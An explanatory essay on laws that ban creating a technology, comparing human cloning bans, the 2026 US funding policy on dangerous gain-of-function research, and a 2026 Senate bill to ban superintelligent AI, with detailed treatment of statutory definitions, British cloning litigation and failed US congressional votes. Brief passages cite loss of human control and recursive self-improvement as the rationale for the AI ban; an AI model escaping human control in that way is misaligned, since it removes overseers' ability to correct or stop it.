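# Laws that ban creating a technology: human cloning, gain-of-function research and frontier AI

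## Banning creation, and the three technologies compared

A creation ban forbids making a thing at all, whereas most technology law lets people make the thing and limits what they do with it. Legislators have used creation bans only occasionally. After scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, governments around the world set out to ban human cloning. The US government has since stopped funding certain gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties) that makes pathogens more dangerous. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

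### Making a thing and using it

A speed limit is a rule on use. A manufacturer may build a car that can go at twice the limit, and the driver breaks no law until the car goes too fast. In most countries, the law on counterfeit money bans creation itself, so printing false banknotes is a crime even if they are never spent.

Lawmakers usually prefer to regulate use because the same technology can do good and harm, and banning its creation gives up the good as well. To justify a ban on creation, they need a reason why waiting for harmful use would be too late. For cloning, the reason was that the attempt itself does harm. In *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (National Research Council, 2002), a US National Academies panel found that many cloned animals died before birth, many newborn clones were abnormal, and the procedure could endanger the mother. For pathogens,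 the reason is that a germ can escape from a laboratory even if the staff never meant to use it on anyone. For superintelligence, it is loss of control. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the aim of a proposed ban as stopping companies "from building machines humans cannot control" in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

One speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in the 107th Congress (2001–2002) did not accept this reasoning for cloning, pointing out that people worry about the sale of human organs, yet few want to ban organ transplantation. The speaker wanted Congress to ban the copying of whole human beings but keep the laboratory technique legal.

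That proposal is hard to classify. A law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus bans the creation of cloned children, but it only restricts the use of cloned embryos, because scientists may still make them. Much of the American argument over cloning was about whether the law should ban making cloned embryos or only cloned children.

### Four legal forms

Governments that want to stop a technology have mostly used criminal bans, moratoriums with sunset clauses, funding conditions or treaties. Funding conditions do not affect private laboratories that need no public money, and a country's courts cannot reach foreign laboratories. Some of the things a law forbids may already exist when it is passed.

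A criminal ban makes the act an offence for everyone in the country, whoever funds the work. Canada's 2004 law is an example: "No person shall knowingly create a human clone by using any technique". *Cloning Policy in the United States*, an overview by The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes human cloning, contrasts this wording with American bills, which tend to name a specific procedure. The main attraction of a criminal ban is that it covers private laboratories. The National Research Council panel noted that private fertility clinics, outside federal regulation, already had access to many of the necessary techniques, and that some groups had announced plans to clone people. It concluded that a ban with substantial penalties would deter them better than a voluntary system or a moratorium. The first cloning bill in the House, in March 1997, carried a civil penalty of at most $5,000, which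 a well-funded clinic could treat as a fee. A Senate bill of 1998 set the fine at $1,000,000.

However, a country's ban applies only within its borders. *Human Cloning* (2002), a staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, sets out the case against any ban, including the prediction that leading scientists would move to more permissive countries and that someone abroad would do the forbidden work anyway. A ban on making something also doesn't automatically cover what people have already made. A draft cloning bill in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council applied only to nuclear transfers performed after its enactment. To cover older products, a drafter has to add a separate rule on possession or destruction.

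A moratorium can cover the same people as a permanent ban while it lasts, but it ends unless legislators renew it. In June 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel advising President Bill Clinton, recommended a federal prohibition on cloning a child that would expire after three to five years, with an expert report due before then. The commission's members agreed that cloning was unsafe at the time, a finding that could change, but they had not settled whether it would still be wrong if it became safe. The Domestic Policy Council draft followed the same plan, expiring after five years with a report due six months earlier. Critics at the ETC Group, then named RAFI, replied that "A five year ban is no ban at all", because the law would lapse at about the time cloning became commercially attractive.

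The National Research Council panel proposed a compromise between these positions, a ban with no expiry date but with a scientific review within five years. Legislators would reconsider the ban only if the review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national debate favoured reopening the question. If legislators deadlocked, the ban would stay in force, whereas under a sunset clause it would lapse. Because Congress deadlocks easily on this subject, that difference may matter more than the number of years.

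Some moratoriums end when a specified event occurs, not on a set date. Sanders' March 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. A draft of the bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes a call, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus is harder to verify than the passage of a law because there is no agreed test for it. A statute with that condition would have to name someone to decide when it was met, or the moratorium could run indefinitely.

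A funding condition denies public money to an activity without making the activity a crime. Clinton barred federal funds for human cloning within days of the Dolly news. The order did not cover private money, and for that reason the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that wanted a ban, called it "largely symbolic" in *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. That judgment is too harsh for funding conditions in general, since most academic biology in the United States depends on federal grants. A condition can also cover an institution's work outside the funded project. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an institution that takes federal life-science money must report each year any dangerous gain-of-function work that others fund on its premises. Researchers who fail to report such work when it arises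 unexpectedly in a federal project can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years. The policy strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and failure to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funding and contracts.

A funding condition can keep a government from paying for an experiment abroad but cannot prevent the experiment. It can also favor existing materials over new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* describes how President George W. Bush in August 2001 allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed.

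Only a treaty can bind foreign governments, and it binds only those that join. Each member must then pass and enforce its own law for the treaty to affect private laboratories. A treaty can also cover existing stock, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by requiring its members to destroy their stockpiles as well as stop production. On human cloning, the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. How much the lack of a treaty matters depends on the technology. A child cloned abroad poses little danger to people in a country that forbids cloning. A pandemic germ made abroad could reach them within weeks, and so could the effects of an AI system beyond human control.

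### Cloning and Dolly

Scientists clone mammals by somatic cell nuclear transfer, or SCNT. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. The procedure begins in the same way whatever its purpose:

1. Take an egg cell and remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA.
2. Put in the nucleus of a body cell from the individual to be copied.
3. Stimulate the egg with chemicals or an electric current, so that it begins to divide.
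4. Grow it in the laboratory for a few days until it becomes a blastocyst, an early embryo of roughly 64 to 200 cells.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor then places the blastocyst in a uterus, with the aim of producing a child. The child would have virtually the same genes as the donor of the body cell, apart from a small amount of DNA that remains in the egg outside the nucleus. In research cloning, scientists instead take the blastocyst apart and grow stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. They hoped, for example, to treat Parkinson's disease with new brain cells that the patient's immune system would not reject. When the President's Council staff wrote in January 2002, researchers had reported only experiments that resembled the first steps toward such a therapy.

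Because both kinds of cloning share these four steps, a legislature can either ban the nuclear transfer, which ends research cloning too, or ban the transfer to a uterus, which leaves cloned embryos lawful in laboratories. The President's Council on Bioethics staff paper gives the enforcement argument for the earlier ban. It argues that companies could keep their embryo work secret and that a doctor could begin a cloned pregnancy almost undetected under patient confidentiality. The state's only remedy would then be forced abortion, which neither side of the abortion debate would accept. Supporters of the later ban answered that it would prevent cloned babies just as well, without harming medicine. In the council's July 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, members agreed unanimously that federal law should ban reproductive cloning indefinitely, but they split on research cloning.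 Ten wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted to let the work proceed under strict regulation.

Dolly the sheep turned human cloning from speculation into a matter for lawmakers. She was born to a surrogate ewe on 5 July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, which announced the result the following February. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*, she was not the first cloned mammal, as another team had cloned a sheep from an embryo cell in 1984. Dolly came from a mammary cell of a six-year-old ewe, and until then biologists had thought that a specialised adult cell could not give rise to a whole animal. Cloning an adult, unlike cloning an embryo, copies a known individual. If the method worked in people, a living or dead person could have what the National Bioethics Advisory Commission described as a "delayed" genetic twin.

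The method was also very inefficient. According to AnimalResearch.info's *Cloning Dolly the sheep*, the team fused 277 eggs with body cells, obtained 29 early embryos, placed them in 13 ewes and got one lamb. Legislators could therefore argue for a ban without relying on any religious view of the embryo, because the same success rate in women would mean many donors, many failed pregnancies and perhaps some severely damaged children. The first House bill appeared within days of the news. In June 1997 Clinton asked Congress to ban any attempt to create a human being by the method that produced Dolly (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997). Federal rules did not restrict privately funded work, and a physicist soon announced plans for a cloning clinic, so many members of both parties thought a funding condition was too weak.

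### Gain-of-function research

Cloning depends on one recognisable technique, whereas gain-of-function research is defined by its results. It includes breeding and engineering rice to survive floods or drought, one of the harmless examples in Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research*. The dispute concerns work on germs and toxins. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, describes gain-of-function research as work that increases an agent's ability to cause disease, to spread, or to infect new kinds of host. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines. The danger is that the laboratory then holds a worse germ than any found in nature.

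Dangerous experiments are a tiny share of what biologists call gain-of-function research. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) summarizes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues of 20,099 papers that use the term in their title or abstract. About 73% of the papers concerned mutations in human disease and similar subjects, with no microbe involved, and 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

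In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, presented the July 2026 policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. However, the policy is a funding condition, and according to one of its footnotes, stopping all such work would take a further statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) had already explained that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, except for work with a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. The American Society for Microbiology objected in a public statement that shutting down the policy's broadly defined categories of research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Its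 strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

### Frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers train a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers over vast quantities of data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and regulators find it useful because they can estimate it before the model exists. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, so capability might rise faster than people can follow, and the feared end point is superintelligence.

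Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold that includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A ban with so low a threshold could therefore have to deal with existing systems from its first day.

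The table sets the three American efforts side by side.

| Technology | Who wanted the ban | Legal form tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Both parties for reproductive cloning; mainly anti-abortion Republicans for research cloning as well | Federal bans, some with a sunset clause; funding condition | No federal ban became law; the limits on federal money remain |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | The Trump administration | Funding condition | Federal funding prohibited in July 2026; private work mostly outside the policy |
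| Superintelligent AI | Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and a call for international agreements | Announced in September 2026; not law |

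## Defining what may not be made

A ban has to describe what it forbids in terms that also cover techniques nobody has invented yet. Drafters have four main ways to do this, and many statutes combine them. They can name a process, such as somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), or a product, such as a child with the same genes as someone else. They can allow the laboratory work but forbid a later step, usually placing the embryo in a womb. Or they can forbid the work only when someone does it for a particular purpose, as American law does with biological weapons.

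### Process, product, later step and purpose

A ban on a process gives scientists the clearest warning. A biologist knows whether an experiment is nuclear transfer, and a prosecutor can prove it from laboratory records without having to show intent. But the ban covers the technique as its drafters understood it, and they may have misunderstood it. Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, found that British judges, a government report and school textbooks all described the Dolly method as taking the nucleus out of a body cell and putting it into an emptied egg. In fact the Roslin team fused the whole mammary cell with the egg. A defendant could argue that a statute forbidding only the removal and transfer of a nucleus did not, read literally, cover the method that had prompted it.

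A ban on a product covers every route to it. A Council of Europe protocol on cloning prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as "sharing with another the same nuclear gene set". Without this definition, a cloner could argue that a clone is not genetically identical because it usually differs from the original in the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus. Spain had adopted similarly broad wording before Dolly the sheep. Its statute covered cloning in any variant and "any other procedure capable of originating several identical human beings", according to *Variations and voids*, a comparison of cloning laws. The 2026 bills on superintelligence also describe a product, which they define by what an AI system can do.

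Drafters of a product ban still have to decide when the product comes into existence. Canada's 2004 Act defines a "human clone" as an embryo, so it also forbids research cloning. The Council of Europe's protocol uses the phrase "human being", which leaves room to argue about whether embryos are covered. A product ban could also take effect too late, because nobody can confirm that a child is a clone until there is a child to test. The protocol addresses this by banning any intervention "seeking" to create a clone, which makes the scientist's purpose part of the offence.

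A ban on a later step leaves the research lawful and makes a single act by a particular doctor the crime. Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill, as The New Atlantis describes it, would have prohibited implanting the product of SCNT in a woman's uterus, and would have expired after ten years. Because the bill also specified the process, it did not cover cloned embryos made in other ways. Opponents of research cloning had a different complaint. *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research*, in The New Atlantis, objects that such laws apply the word "cloning" only to the transfer, although the embryo is already a clone by then. That disagreement did much to keep Congress from passing any ban.

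The American statute on biological weapons defines the offence by purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. A laboratory may grow the same germ to make a vaccine. When Congress created the offence in 1990, it said it did not intend to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development", according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

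Intent is hard to prove, and in 2001 Congress made prosecution easier. According to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress rewrote the definition of "for use as a weapon" to include developing or possessing an agent for anything other than a peaceful purpose. It also added a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A prosecutor can now build a case on the type or quantity of agent a person holds, without direct evidence of what they planned to do with it.

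A purpose test suits weapons because the same act can be good or bad depending on why someone does it. It does little to prevent accidents, such as a laboratory leak or the loss of control over an AI system. Section 175 leaves a virologist free to make a flu strain more transmissible in order to study it. The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research therefore had to use a definition based on what an experiment is likely to produce.

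### A British law that depended on fertilisation

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 resulted from a government inquiry that began in 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby. The Act required anyone who created a human embryo outside the body to have a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and included an egg in the process of fertilisation.

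The Act also had a clause against cloning, which barred the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from elsewhere. *never mind the law on cloning*, from the British fertility and genomics charity PET, explains that scientists later developed a technique that uses eggs, not embryos, as the recipient cells. Read strictly, the clause did not cover this technique.

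Nuclear transfer into an egg involves no fertilisation, so it was also unclear whether the Act's definition of an embryo covered cloned embryos. In 1997 government lawyers advised that a court would interpret the Act according to its purpose and treat them as covered. Ministers and the regulator, the HFEA, acted on that advice, and the HFEA announced that it would never license cloning as a fertility treatment. In early 2001 Parliament approved wider purposes for embryo research, which the government took to include research cloning under licence.

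Bruno Quintavalle, director of the Pro-Life Alliance, then asked the High Court to declare that cloned embryos lay outside the Act, although the alliance opposed all human cloning. Pattinson and Kind explain that the alliance expected such a ruling to force Parliament to pass a new law, which it hoped would be a complete ban. The court ruled in the alliance's favour on 15 November 2001. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane held that the product of nuclear transfer could not be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete". From that day anyone in Britain could clone a human embryo without a licence, for research or for a pregnancy.

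The government appealed. According to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), it also introduced an emergency bill on 21 November, which went through all its stages in the House of Lords on 26 November and in the House of Commons on 29 November. The bill became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) makes it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years.

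Lord Hunt, the health minister, explained the wording in a debate recorded in UK Parliament's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001). The drafters had avoided "cloning" and "cell nuclear replacement" because "such terms mean different things to different people" in a fast-moving science. They named fertilisation as the one acceptable origin of an embryo instead of listing the forbidden ones. The HFEA controlled what happened to embryos created by fertilisation, and nobody could put any other embryo in a woman.

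Baroness Knight of Collingtree mocked the rush to pass a law because of one Italian scientist ("some sledgehammer, some nut"), but her main objection was that the bill covered too little. It would not stop anyone from creating cloned embryos, exporting them, or putting them in an animal or an artificial womb. She also doubted that it covered an embryo made by fusing a human cell with an animal's egg, because no court had decided whether such a hybrid was human. The use of animals or artificial wombs was a remote prospect in 2001, but the gap in the rules on research was immediate, as Lord Hunt admitted that research on cloned embryos would stay unregulated while the appeal was pending.

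The High Court's ruling stood for about two months, until the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed it on 18 January 2002. PET's *cloned embryos are covered by uk law* quotes Lord Phillips, one of the three judges, as saying that Parliament would certainly have included cloned embryos in 1990 if it had known of the technique. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal on 13 March 2003.

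According to the summary of *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the words "where fertilisation is complete" fixed when protection began and did not limit how an embryo might be created. Lord Bingham said that judges should give effect to Parliament's purpose, and that if they followed only the literal wording, drafters would feel obliged to provide for every contingency. Lord Steyn added that courts should normally apply an Act to present-day conditions. Lord Bingham cited as an example an earlier ruling that a tape recording was a "document".

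The losing side thought the judges had rewritten the Act. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a commentary published by PET, asked why Parliament would have included a clause against nuclear replacement if it had not meant to ban cloning. The objection has some force, because the judges interpreted the definition of an embryo by its purpose but kept to the letter of the anti-cloning clause. Together, these readings allowed research cloning under licence, which was what the government wanted in 2001. But there was a reason to treat the provisions differently. A wide reading of the definition gave cloned embryos the protection the Act existed to give, whereas a wide reading of the clause would have prohibited something its words did not describe. Even so, drafters cannot rely on judges to make up for a law's wording in this way, since one judge had already read the same words the other way.

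The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) later redefined an embryo as a live human embryo, including an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". It also replaced the 2001 Act, whose repeal took effect on 1 October 2009, with a stricter test. A doctor may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. The embryo must come from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, with no changes to its nuclear or mitochondrial DNA and no added cells.

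Such a strict list also excludes some treatments that people want. Mitochondrial replacement, which uses or builds on nuclear transfer science, gives an embryo healthy mitochondria from a donor so that it does not inherit a disease from its mother. The result is not a clone, but the ban on altered DNA would have covered it. Parliament anticipated this and let ministers make an exception by regulation, which they did in 2015. The HFEA approved the first application in June 2017. The Act has no such exception for eggs or sperm grown from stem cells in a laboratory. If that technique becomes a safe fertility treatment, Parliament will have to amend the Act before clinics can offer it.

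### Reprogrammed cells and the proposal by Lo

Reprogramming turns an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, back into a stem cell that can form any tissue of the body. This induced pluripotent stem cell, or iPS cell, is made without an egg or the transfer of a nucleus. It cannot become an embryo on its own because it does not readily form the placenta and other supporting tissues.

Researchers have found a way round this in mice. They double the chromosomes in an early embryo's cells, so that those cells can form a placenta but not a body, and then add iPS cells. The resulting mouse develops entirely from the iPS cells, so it is a genetic copy of the animal whose body cell was used to make them. *Time to Reconsider Stem Cell Induction Strategies*, a 2012 review, called this cloning and reported that nobody appeared to be using it with human cells. A 2019 review, *Research and therapy with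 induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)*, still considered human cloning by this route theoretical. Standard human iPS cells resemble a kind of mouse cell that does poorly in such experiments. Researchers can convert them into a more promising state, but the review found it unclear how well the converted cells would work.

In *Cloning mice and men* (2010), Bernard Lo, Parham and colleagues compared state, national and international rules on cloning. According to the Biopolitical Times summary, *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, some rules addressed SCNT, while others addressed the creation of genetically identical humans, "replication", the transfer of cloned cells into a uterus, or asexual reproduction. The group concluded that narrow policies could not keep up with techniques such as reprogramming. A ban on SCNT misses cloning from iPS cells, while a ban on creating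 genetically identical humans covers it. A ban on transferring "cloned" cells may also miss it if the statute defines cloning as nuclear transfer, as Feinstein's bill in effect did.

The group itself proposed forbidding anyone to place in a uterus a "totipotent entity" whose genes nearly match those of a person who exists or has existed. This combines a definition of the product with a ban on a later step. The group wanted the ban to cover animal uteruses as well as human ones, which answers one of Baroness Knight's objections, though not the one about artificial wombs. The word "nearly" stops a cloner from avoiding the ban by changing a few genes, but it gives courts no numerical threshold. "Totipotent" is also disputed. Public Discourse distinguishes a strict sense, the ability to develop as an organised whole into an adult, from a weaker sense, the ability to produce every type of cell,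 including those of the placenta. Something totipotent only in the weaker sense would grow into a tumour if a doctor transferred it to a womb, so a statute would need to specify the strict sense.

Lo's group also wanted the ban to last until there was good evidence that cloning was safe and public agreement that it was acceptable. The group wrote that legalisation "should not occur simply because a ban was not renewed". The National Research Council panel similarly objected to sunset clauses.

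### Embryo models

Scientists can now induce stem cells to organise themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, such as blastoids, which model blastocysts. Laboratories make these models without fertilisation or nuclear transfer, and use them to study early development without real embryos.

Freethinkers International's *Why lab-grown human embryo models are not yet the real thing* (2026) summarises a University of Sydney study that tested four leading methods of making blastoids, or models of the blastocyst, against a reference map built from more than 14,000 single-cell profiles from human embryos. Some methods reproduced the three main cell lineages fairly well, while others left out cell types or produced cells that matched no known stage of development. None copied a natural blastocyst perfectly. Blastoids cannot develop into a human embryo, so for now they cannot be used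 to produce cloned children. A definition that depends on this inability will need revisiting if the models improve.

The legal status of embryo models in 2026 varies by country. McKay (2026) reported in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no law in the United States decides when a model stops being a model. France is preparing to update its bioethics law, and Willows (2026) asked in *Embryo research and stem cells in France* what the update might mean for models. In Australia, the New South Wales *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* defines a human embryo to include an entity that arises from any process that "initiates organised development". This could cover some models that the state's legislators did not know about.

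British law is less clear. The phrase "any other process" in the 2008 Act applies to eggs, and a blastoid does not start from an egg. Whether a blastoid counts as a "live human embryo" is disputed, and the Act gives no test for deciding. Ministers can add to the definition by regulation "in the light of developments in science or medicine", but they would need some view of which features of a model matter. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, reported that Naomi Moris and colleagues had proposed an ethical framework for research on the models.

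### Four techniques under four definitions

The table applies one sample ban of each type to these techniques. The process ban forbids SCNT with human cells. The product ban forbids creating a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, as in the Council of Europe protocol. The later-step ban is the British offence of 2001. The purpose ban, modelled on section 175, forbids making an embryo in order to produce a copy of a person.

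| Technique | Process ban | Product ban | Later-step ban | Purpose ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNT | Covers it, including research cloning | Covers an attempt to produce a child; research embryos are arguable | Covers transfer to a woman; laboratory embryos stay lawful | Covers it if the prosecutor proves the aim; research stays lawful |
| Embryo splitting | Misses it | Covers it, even when a couple only wants more embryos to try | Misses it, because the original embryo came from fertilisation | Probably misses it when the aim is a successful pregnancy |
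| iPS cells added to a helper embryo | Misses it | Covers an attempt to produce a child | Doubtful, because the helper embryo came from fertilisation | Covers it if the prosecutor proves the aim |
| Stem-cell embryo models | Misses them | Misses them while they cannot become a child | Covers transfer only if a model counts as an embryo | Misses them when the aim is research |

Embryo splitting, which happens naturally when identical twins form, is an awkward case for the product ban. A clinic might split a woman's only embryo to improve her chance of having a baby. The twins would share all their nuclear genes, even though nobody wanted to copy a known person. The 2001 offence does not cover splitting, so Lord Hunt relied on the regulator, the HFEA, which had already refused to license the procedure for treatment. A country without a licensing body, such as the United States, could not use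 that solution.

The third row shows a weakness in the British wording of 2001. If someone applied the mouse technique to humans, the helper embryo would come from fertilisation, so a defendant could claim the exemption for fertilised embryos even though the child would be a clone. The 2008 Act closes this gap by excluding any embryo with an added cell.

### How a bad definition comes to light

A definition that is too narrow can go unnoticed for years. Parliament wrote its clause against cloning in 1990, and Dolly the sheep made it obsolete in 1997. The High Court found the wider gap in the law only in 2001, because a campaign group had looked for it. By then a scientist could lawfully have exploited it.

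People tend to notice sooner when a definition is too broad, because those whose work it covers have a reason to object. Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell's 1998 bill would have outlawed research aimed at cloning a person "or otherwise creating a human embryo". The last phrase describes ordinary IVF, and The New Atlantis concluded that the bill would have strictly limited IVF research. Such a phrase does no harm if legislators delete it in committee, but if it becomes law, laboratories may, out of caution, drop lawful work that resembles the banned work, and that loss is difficult to measure.

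Drafters can reduce both errors by defining the product broadly and listing exceptions, as Parliament did with mitochondrial disease, or by letting a minister update the definition. Updating by regulation is much faster than passing a new Act, but it lets a minister widen a criminal offence with less scrutiny from legislators. The 2008 Act bars ministers from using this power to bring anything containing animal DNA within the ordinary definition of an embryo. Broad wording is riskier in the United States, where courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague.

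## Why Congress never passed a human cloning ban

American legislators agreed that nobody should create a cloned child, but they disagreed about whether to ban research cloning too. Senator Barbara Boxer of California thought in December 2001 that a ban on human cloning alone would get "100 to 0" in the Senate, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Votes* (2001). Some members wanted a total ban, which would outlaw both reproductive and research cloning. Others wanted a partial ban, which would outlaw creating cloned children but leave cloned embryos legal in laboratories. The House of Representatives passed a total ban twice, but the Senate never held a final vote on either kind.

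| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Senate | Whether to take up S. 1601, a total ban | 42–54; 60 needed |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Greenwood substitute, a partial ban for ten years | 178–249 |
| 31 July 2001 | House | H.R. 2505, a total ban | 265–162, passed |
| 3 December 2001 | Senate | Whether to end debate on a rider with a six-month moratorium and oil drilling | 1–94; 60 needed |
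| 18 June 2002 | Senate | Whether to end debate on an insurance bill, which removed a rider on cloning patents | 65–31, debate ended |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Greenwood substitute again | 174–231 |
| 27 February 2003 | House | H.R. 534, a total ban | 241–155, passed |
| 2007 | House | DeGette bill, a partial ban | 204–213 |

### The 1997 order and the commission's advice

President Clinton's order of 4 March 1997 against federal funding for human cloning needed no vote in Congress. Clinton (1997) pointed out in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* that federal agencies' existing limits on paying for embryo research did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation and did not bind every agency. The order closed both gaps. Clinton had also given the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to review the legal and ethical questions.

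The commission recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to decide again with better evidence. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, it also asked states to put a sunset clause in any bans of their own, and asked Congress to word the federal ban so that it would not restrict other research. In the meantime, it wanted private clinics and companies to observe the funding moratorium voluntarily.

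The bill that Clinton sent Congress in June 1997 followed this advice. Opponents of abortion disliked it because its ban was temporary and because it let scientists use nuclear transfer to clone cells and tissues. Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas, who became the Senate's leading advocate of a total ban, believed human cloning had no legitimate use and argued in 1998 that a limited moratorium implied it might one day have one.

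### The Senate vote of February 1998

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced a plan to clone a human being. Within weeks the Senate had two rival bills. Dianne Feinstein of California and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, both Democrats, sponsored a partial ban. Republicans Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Majority Leader Trent Lott sponsored S. 1601, which would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT). Vote Smart's *Human Cloning Research bill* lists a maximum sentence of ten years. The bill would also have set up a 25-member commission to advise on new biomedical technology.

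Republican leaders brought S. 1601 to the floor about a week after its introduction. Senators had held general hearings on cloning in 1997, but none on this bill. Ending debate in the Senate takes a cloture vote, which needs 60 senators on most bills. The cloture vote on 11 February applied only to the motion to begin considering the bill.

Opponents in the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*, objected mostly to the bill's wording and to how fast it was moving. Orrin Hatch of Utah chaired the Judiciary Committee, which would normally examine a new federal crime. He had written to Frist that the bill defined neither "embryo" nor "somatic cell", and asked how it would treat a fertility therapy for women with defective mitochondria. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, a conservative Republican, mentioned his daughter's diabetes and wanted the medical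 community to have a hearing first. Connie Mack of Florida, also a Republican, had survived cancer and lost both parents and a brother to it. He warned colleagues against voting for a bill merely to show that they opposed cloning.

Bond and Frist replied that S. 1601 would stop no research then under way. Frist, a surgeon, challenged scientists to produce a single peer-reviewed study that the bill would have banned. In a letter that Bond placed in the record, the endocrinologist Joel Brind acknowledged that the bill would put "real restrictions on stem cell research" but argued that they were justified. The two statements are compatible because nobody had yet reported deriving stem cells from cloned human embryos. The senators were arguing about experiments that scientists might want to do later.

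Cloture failed by 42 votes to 54. All 42 votes in favor came from Republicans, and 12 other Republicans voted against it with the Democrats. The count is only a rough measure of opinion on the bill. Hatch and Slade Gorton of Washington voted for cloture because they wanted the debate to continue, although both worried about the bill's effect on research. Some who voted against cloture, such as Joseph Biden of Delaware, supported a ban but wanted hearings first. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, nobody tried to pass the Feinstein–Kennedy bill afterward.

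Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina told the Senate that polls showed the public found the cloning of human beings "repugnant", and both sides accepted this. But the bill's fate depended on the question of cloned embryos in a laboratory, and polls about cloning people did not show what voters thought about that.

### Why each side preferred no law to the other's law

Supporters of a total ban mostly held that an embryo is a human life, so making one to destroy it is wrong whatever the medical benefit. Bond also argued, as the President's Council staff later would, that the government could not enforce a partial ban, so such a ban would fail even to prevent the birth of cloned children.

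Many supporters of a total ban thought a partial ban was worse than no law. If scientists may create a cloned embryo but nobody may place it in a womb, its only lawful use is research. Brind's letter called such a law "worse than no legislation at all" because it would require the destruction of embryos, not just permit it. In 2002 the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender, quoted by The New Atlantis, similarly objected to creating "a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Critics came to call these bills "clone-and-kill" laws.

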